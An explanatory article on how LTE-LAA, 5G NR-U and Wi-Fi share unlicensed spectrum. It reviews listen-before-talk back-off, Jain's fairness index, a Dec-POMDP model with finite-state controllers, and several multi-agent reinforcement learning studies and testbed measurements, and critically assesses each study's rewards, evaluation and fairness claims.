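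4. It transmits when the count reaches zero. If a Wi-Fi transmission fails, the device doubles its contention window before trying again.

The random count, or back-off, keeps transmitters from all starting at once when the channel becomes free. Two transmitters that both draw from 0 to 15 pick the same number one time in 16, and each counts down for 68 microseconds on average. If they draw from 0 to 1,023, they tie one time in 1,024, but the average countdown is 4.6 milliseconds. An empty back-off step wastes only 9 microseconds instead of a whole packet's time, so these networks can exceed the 37% limit.

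The rules do not ensure equal shares, though. According to Sathya and colleagues, when an LAA base station sends ordinary data near Wi-Fi, it may hold the channel for 8 milliseconds at a time, while Wi-Fi may hold it for about 2.5. If both win the channel equally often, LAA gets 76% of the transmission time.

Engineers usually measure the fairness of such a split with Jain's index. For throughputs x₁, …, x_N, it is

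J = (x₁ + … + x_N)² ÷ [N(x₁² + … + x_N²)]

The index is 1 if all shares are equal and 1/N if one transmitter gets everything. The 76% to 24% split has an index of 0.79.

### A Dec-POMDP for the shared channel

Shih and Moraffah describe the contest for one channel with these parts:

| Part of the model | In the radio problem |
|---|---|
| Agents | LAA base stations and Wi-Fi access points |
| State | The number of agents now on the channel |
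| Actions | A contention window of 15, 31, 63, 127, 255, 511 or 1,023 |
| Observation | The time from the start of sensing to the end of the back-off |
| Reward | The sum of all agents' throughputs, weighted for fairness |

The contention window is a sensible setting to control. In *QoS-Aware State-Augmented Learnable Framework for 5G NR-U/Wi-Fi Coexistence*, Fasihi and Mark (2025) compared it with other settings in a simulation. Controlling the contention window gave smoother adaptation and kept delays within their limits more often.

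The state is simplified to the number of agents on the channel. It omits how much longer their transmissions will last, so it lacks the Markov property. This matters little for the learning method, which uses the agents' histories and rewards but not the state.

At each step, agent n contributes

Rₙ = ln(Jₙ × Tₙ + 1)

where Tₙ is the data it delivered divided by the time it took, including sensing. Jₙ is Jain's index, computed from agent n's latest throughput and the others' previous ones. Agent n's contributions accumulate from step to step, and the team receives the total for all agents.

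Suppose two agents share a 30 Mbit/s channel and their throughputs are steady. They contribute 2 × ln 16 = 5.5 per step if each gets 15, 4.6 if one gets 24 and the other 6, and 2.8 if one gets all 30. Total throughput would be 30 in all three cases. Shih and Moraffah wanted to avoid rewarding total throughput because LAA's longer transmissions could then push Wi-Fi off the channel.

### Finite-state controllers

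The contest for the channel has no fixed end, so an agent's history grows forever. Shih and Moraffah therefore give each agent a finite-state controller, a policy with a limited number of memory states. It has three parts:

- a starting distribution, which gives the probability of beginning in each memory state;
- an action rule π(a | z), which gives the probability of action a in memory state z;
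- an update rule ω(z′ | z, a, o), which gives the probability of moving to memory state z′ after action a and observation o.

A controller for an access point might have two memory states, "quiet" and "crowded". It uses a window of 15 in the quiet state and 255 in the crowded state. It switches to the crowded state after a long wait and returns to the quiet state after a short one. It stores only its current memory state, which suits small devices.

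The number of memory states an agent needs depends on what it can do and observe. In the simulation, an LAA base station that chooses a larger window is also allowed to transmit for longer, from 3 milliseconds with a window of 15 up to 10 milliseconds with the two largest windows. A Wi-Fi access point always sends one packet, which takes 4 milliseconds. The two agents may therefore need to respond differently to the same long wait, and a controller size that suits one may be too small for the other.

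Shih and Moraffah let the data determine each controller's size. Before learning, they model the probabilities of moving to memory states 1, 2, 3, … as pieces broken off a stick of length 1. The first piece is a random fraction V₁ of the stick, the second is a random fraction V₂ of what remains, and so on. Later pieces tend to be small, so a controller uses many memory states only if the data support them.

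The test used two LAA base stations and two Wi-Fi access points on one channel, all with unlimited data to send. The agents learned from 200 episodes of 50 steps each. The estimated value of the joint policy rose, and every controller shrank to a single memory state. A controller with one state cannot store any history, so each agent ended up choosing its window from a fixed distribution, regardless of how long it had waited before.

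The experiment therefore does not support the argument for controllers of different sizes. It is also only weak evidence against it, because the researchers chose settings that favour small controllers and, for lack of computing power, used little data. They report neither the fairness of the result nor a comparison with ordinary back-off, so it is unclear whether the learned policies share the channel better than the existing rules.

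### Who does the learning

The agents in Shih and Moraffah's Dec-POMDP all have the same reward, so the model assumes that a mobile operator cares as much about its neighbours' Wi-Fi as about its own customers. Shih and Moraffah still call the problem non-cooperative, and say that agents in a Dec-POMDP learn "without cooperation or information exchange". This is right in one sense, because the agents have no way to coordinate while they act.

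The learning is not separate either. The method estimates the value of new policies Θ from K recorded episodes, which the agents produced with older policies Π:

V̂(Θ) = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ − r_min) × Wₜ

Here rₜ is the team's reward at step t of episode k, and r_min is the lowest possible reward. The weight Wₜ shows how much more likely the new policies make the recorded actions:

Wₜ = product over all agents n and all steps up to t of p(aₙ | hₙ, Θ) ÷ p(aₙ | hₙ, Π)

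The same product over all agents appears in the update for each agent's controller. To improve one access point's policy, the program therefore needs the actions, observations and policies of all the other agents. It also needs every agent's throughput and the number of users to compute the reward, so this is centralised training with decentralised execution.

Multiplying over all agents also makes the estimate unreliable. If the new policies make every recorded action 10% more likely, the weight after 50 steps is about 117 (1.1⁵⁰) for one agent and about 190 million (1.1²⁰⁰) for four, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate.

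A manufacturer could train all four controllers in a simulator, but it could install only its own. It could improve that controller from its own records only if the other agents keep using the policies that produced the data, because their factors in Wₜ then all equal 1. Even then, it would have to learn the others' throughputs to compute the reward, and the estimate would become outdated as soon as a neighbour changed its software or a new device arrived.

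### Learning from one's own collisions

*Fair Dynamic Spectrum Access via Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Botelho and colleagues, 2025) requires much less of each agent. In every slot, an agent either picks a band to transmit in or stays idle. It finds out only whether its own packet got through, and never learns how many other agents there are or what they did. Its neural network receives its last 15 actions and outcomes and a slot counter that cycles from 0 to 15.

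Each agent computes its reward from its own record. Let w, between 0 and 1, measure how heavily it has recently used the band it picked. With a single band, the rewards are:

- 0.096 × (1 − w) for a success;
- −1.06 × w for a collision;
- 0.0516 for staying idle, or −0.06 if it has been silent for the whole recent period.

When w exceeds 0.46, an agent earns more by staying idle than by transmitting, even if the transmission is certain to succeed. With several bands, agents also receive a bonus for spreading their transmissions.

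If agents collide often early in training, they could all learn to stay silent. The method therefore gives high returns extra weight at first and makes smaller corrections after surprisingly bad results, much like hysteretic updates.

The baseline was a deep Q-learner that received a reward of 3 for a success, −1 for a collision and 0 for staying idle. The table shows five of the twelve settings compared. The baseline's throughput, the share of slots used successfully, was 1.00 in all of them.

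| Agents | Bands | Jain's index, baseline | Jain's index, new method | Throughput, new method | Throughput without the slot counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The baseline agents used every slot by letting a few agents monopolise the bands. With ten agents and one band, one agent transmitted constantly and the other nine got nothing.

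Zhang and colleagues describe their method as up to 89.0% fairer than the baseline, and 48.1% fairer on average. To get these percentages, they divide the gain in the fairness index by the new method's score, so the 89.0% is (0.91 − 0.10) ÷ 0.91. The new method's index in that setting was about nine times the baseline's. Average throughput was 3.65% lower. Each setting had only one run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

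Ten agents achieved 97% throughput, far above the 39% that memoryless transmitters could reach. Much of this gain depends on the slot counter. All the agents count the same slots, so the counter acts as a shared signal that lets them settle into a repeating pattern. Without it, the ten agents' throughput fell to 41%. The counter may also limit fairness. Ten agents cannot divide 16 slots equally. The most even division gives six agents two slots each and the other four one each, for a fairness index of 0.91. This matches the reported value, but the same reasoning does not explain the 0.71 for six agents.

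These agents learn separately, but their goals are not independent, because the researchers gave all of them the same algorithm and rewarded them for leaving room for others. A rival could install an agent rewarded only for its own successes. In one experiment, a jammer occupied one band for a while and the agents shared the remaining capacity fairly among themselves, which suggests that a selfish transmitter could probably keep a band to itself.

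### Mixed networks

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Channel Access in WLANs*, expect devices from different manufacturers to use different learning algorithms. They simulated stations that all send to one access point, some using Q-learning and others a policy-gradient method. During training, the stations upload their histories to the access point, which computes all their updates. The stations share a reward of 1 if the one that has waited longest since its last success gets a packet through, 0 if no station sends, and −1 otherwise.

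Joint training brought throughput to about 98% with equal shares. When five stations learned independently with the same reward, they ended up waiting all the time. The researchers attribute this to non-stationarity, but the reward also discourages a station from sending when the others are waiting. Suppose four stations are waiting and the fifth cannot tell whether it has waited longest. Its expected reward is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 for sending and 0 for waiting.

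Stations trained together can also work beside ordinary Wi-Fi stations. In a four-station network, replacing three ordinary stations with learners raised throughput from 68% to 76% and cut the collision rate from 13.4% to 4.9%, while Jain's fairness index stayed at 0.999. But all these stations belong to one network, whose access point can collect their data.

Neighbouring homes have no such central point. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) note in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Coordinated Spatial Reuse for Next Generation WLANs* that a central controller requires all the access points to be under one management, as in a factory or on a campus. In their design, access points first compete for the channel in the usual way. The winner then invites the others to transmit at the same time, and they exchange short messages that help each one choose a receiver and a power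 level. In a simulation with four access points, total throughput rose from 0.87 packets per slot when none used the method to 1.43 when all did. In mixed groups, the average throughput of the ordinary access points was 0.22, the same as without learners nearby. The learners must be able to interpret each other's messages, which their neural networks encode, so access points from separate training runs might not be able to cooperate.

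A single learner can also adapt to neighbours that never learn. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning With Mixture of Experts for Generalizable Multi Access*, trained a learner in eight environments. It came close to the best possible throughput in six new ones after three updates, and it also adapted when its neighbours changed every 2,000 slots. But by default, the reward counted only total throughput. If a neighbour sends at random in 10% of slots, the best policy under that reward is to send all the time, which succeeds in 90% of slots and blocks everything the neighbour sends.

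An optional fairness term discourages this, but the learner cannot tell its neighbours apart, so it compares its own throughput with their combined total. If it had nine neighbours and matched their combined throughput, it would take half the channel and leave each neighbour about 6%. Jain's index over all ten would be only 0.36.

Chou and colleagues show that fairness between 5G and Wi-Fi can reduce total throughput. Their simulated learner adjusts how long the 5G nodes hold the channel. One reward favours nearly equal throughput per node, while another allows any split with a fairness index of at least 0.8, so one network's nodes can get three times as much as the other's. In one traffic class, the looser reward raised total throughput by 6.5 Mbit/s. The researchers also searched for a fixed transmission time that would raise the total without leaving Wi-Fi worse off than under the default,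 but found none. The learner needs data on both networks' throughput, which rival operators may not want to disclose.

### Measurements on real equipment

All these learning results come from simulations. Tests with real equipment have mostly examined the fixed rules, and they show how much one network's settings can affect its neighbour. *Revisiting LTE LAA* (2019) describes a testbed in which Wi-Fi achieved 67 Mbit/s alone, so an equal share would be 33.5 Mbit/s. When an LAA cell joined, Wi-Fi's throughput ranged from 22% below that share to 60% above it, depending on the LAA cell's traffic class. Wi-Fi did best when the LAA cell could hold the channel for only about a third as long.

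Listen-before-talk can also fail completely if the transmitters cannot detect each other. Sathya and colleagues found such a case on the University of Chicago campus, where AT&T had installed an LAA base station on a pole near the bookstore. They put three Wi-Fi access points inside the building, by windows facing the pole. Each side's signals reached the other too weakly to make it back off, but phones outdoors received both networks at once. Wi-Fi networks normally solve this problem with short messages that reserve the channel, but LAA equipment cannot decode them.

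In the best outdoor conditions, sharing the channel cut LAA's throughput by 35% and Wi-Fi's by 97%, compared with each running alone. Learning to choose better contention windows might not have helped, because an agent in Shih and Moraffah's model observes only how long it had to wait. An access point in that bookstore would have found the channel free whether or not the base station was transmitting.
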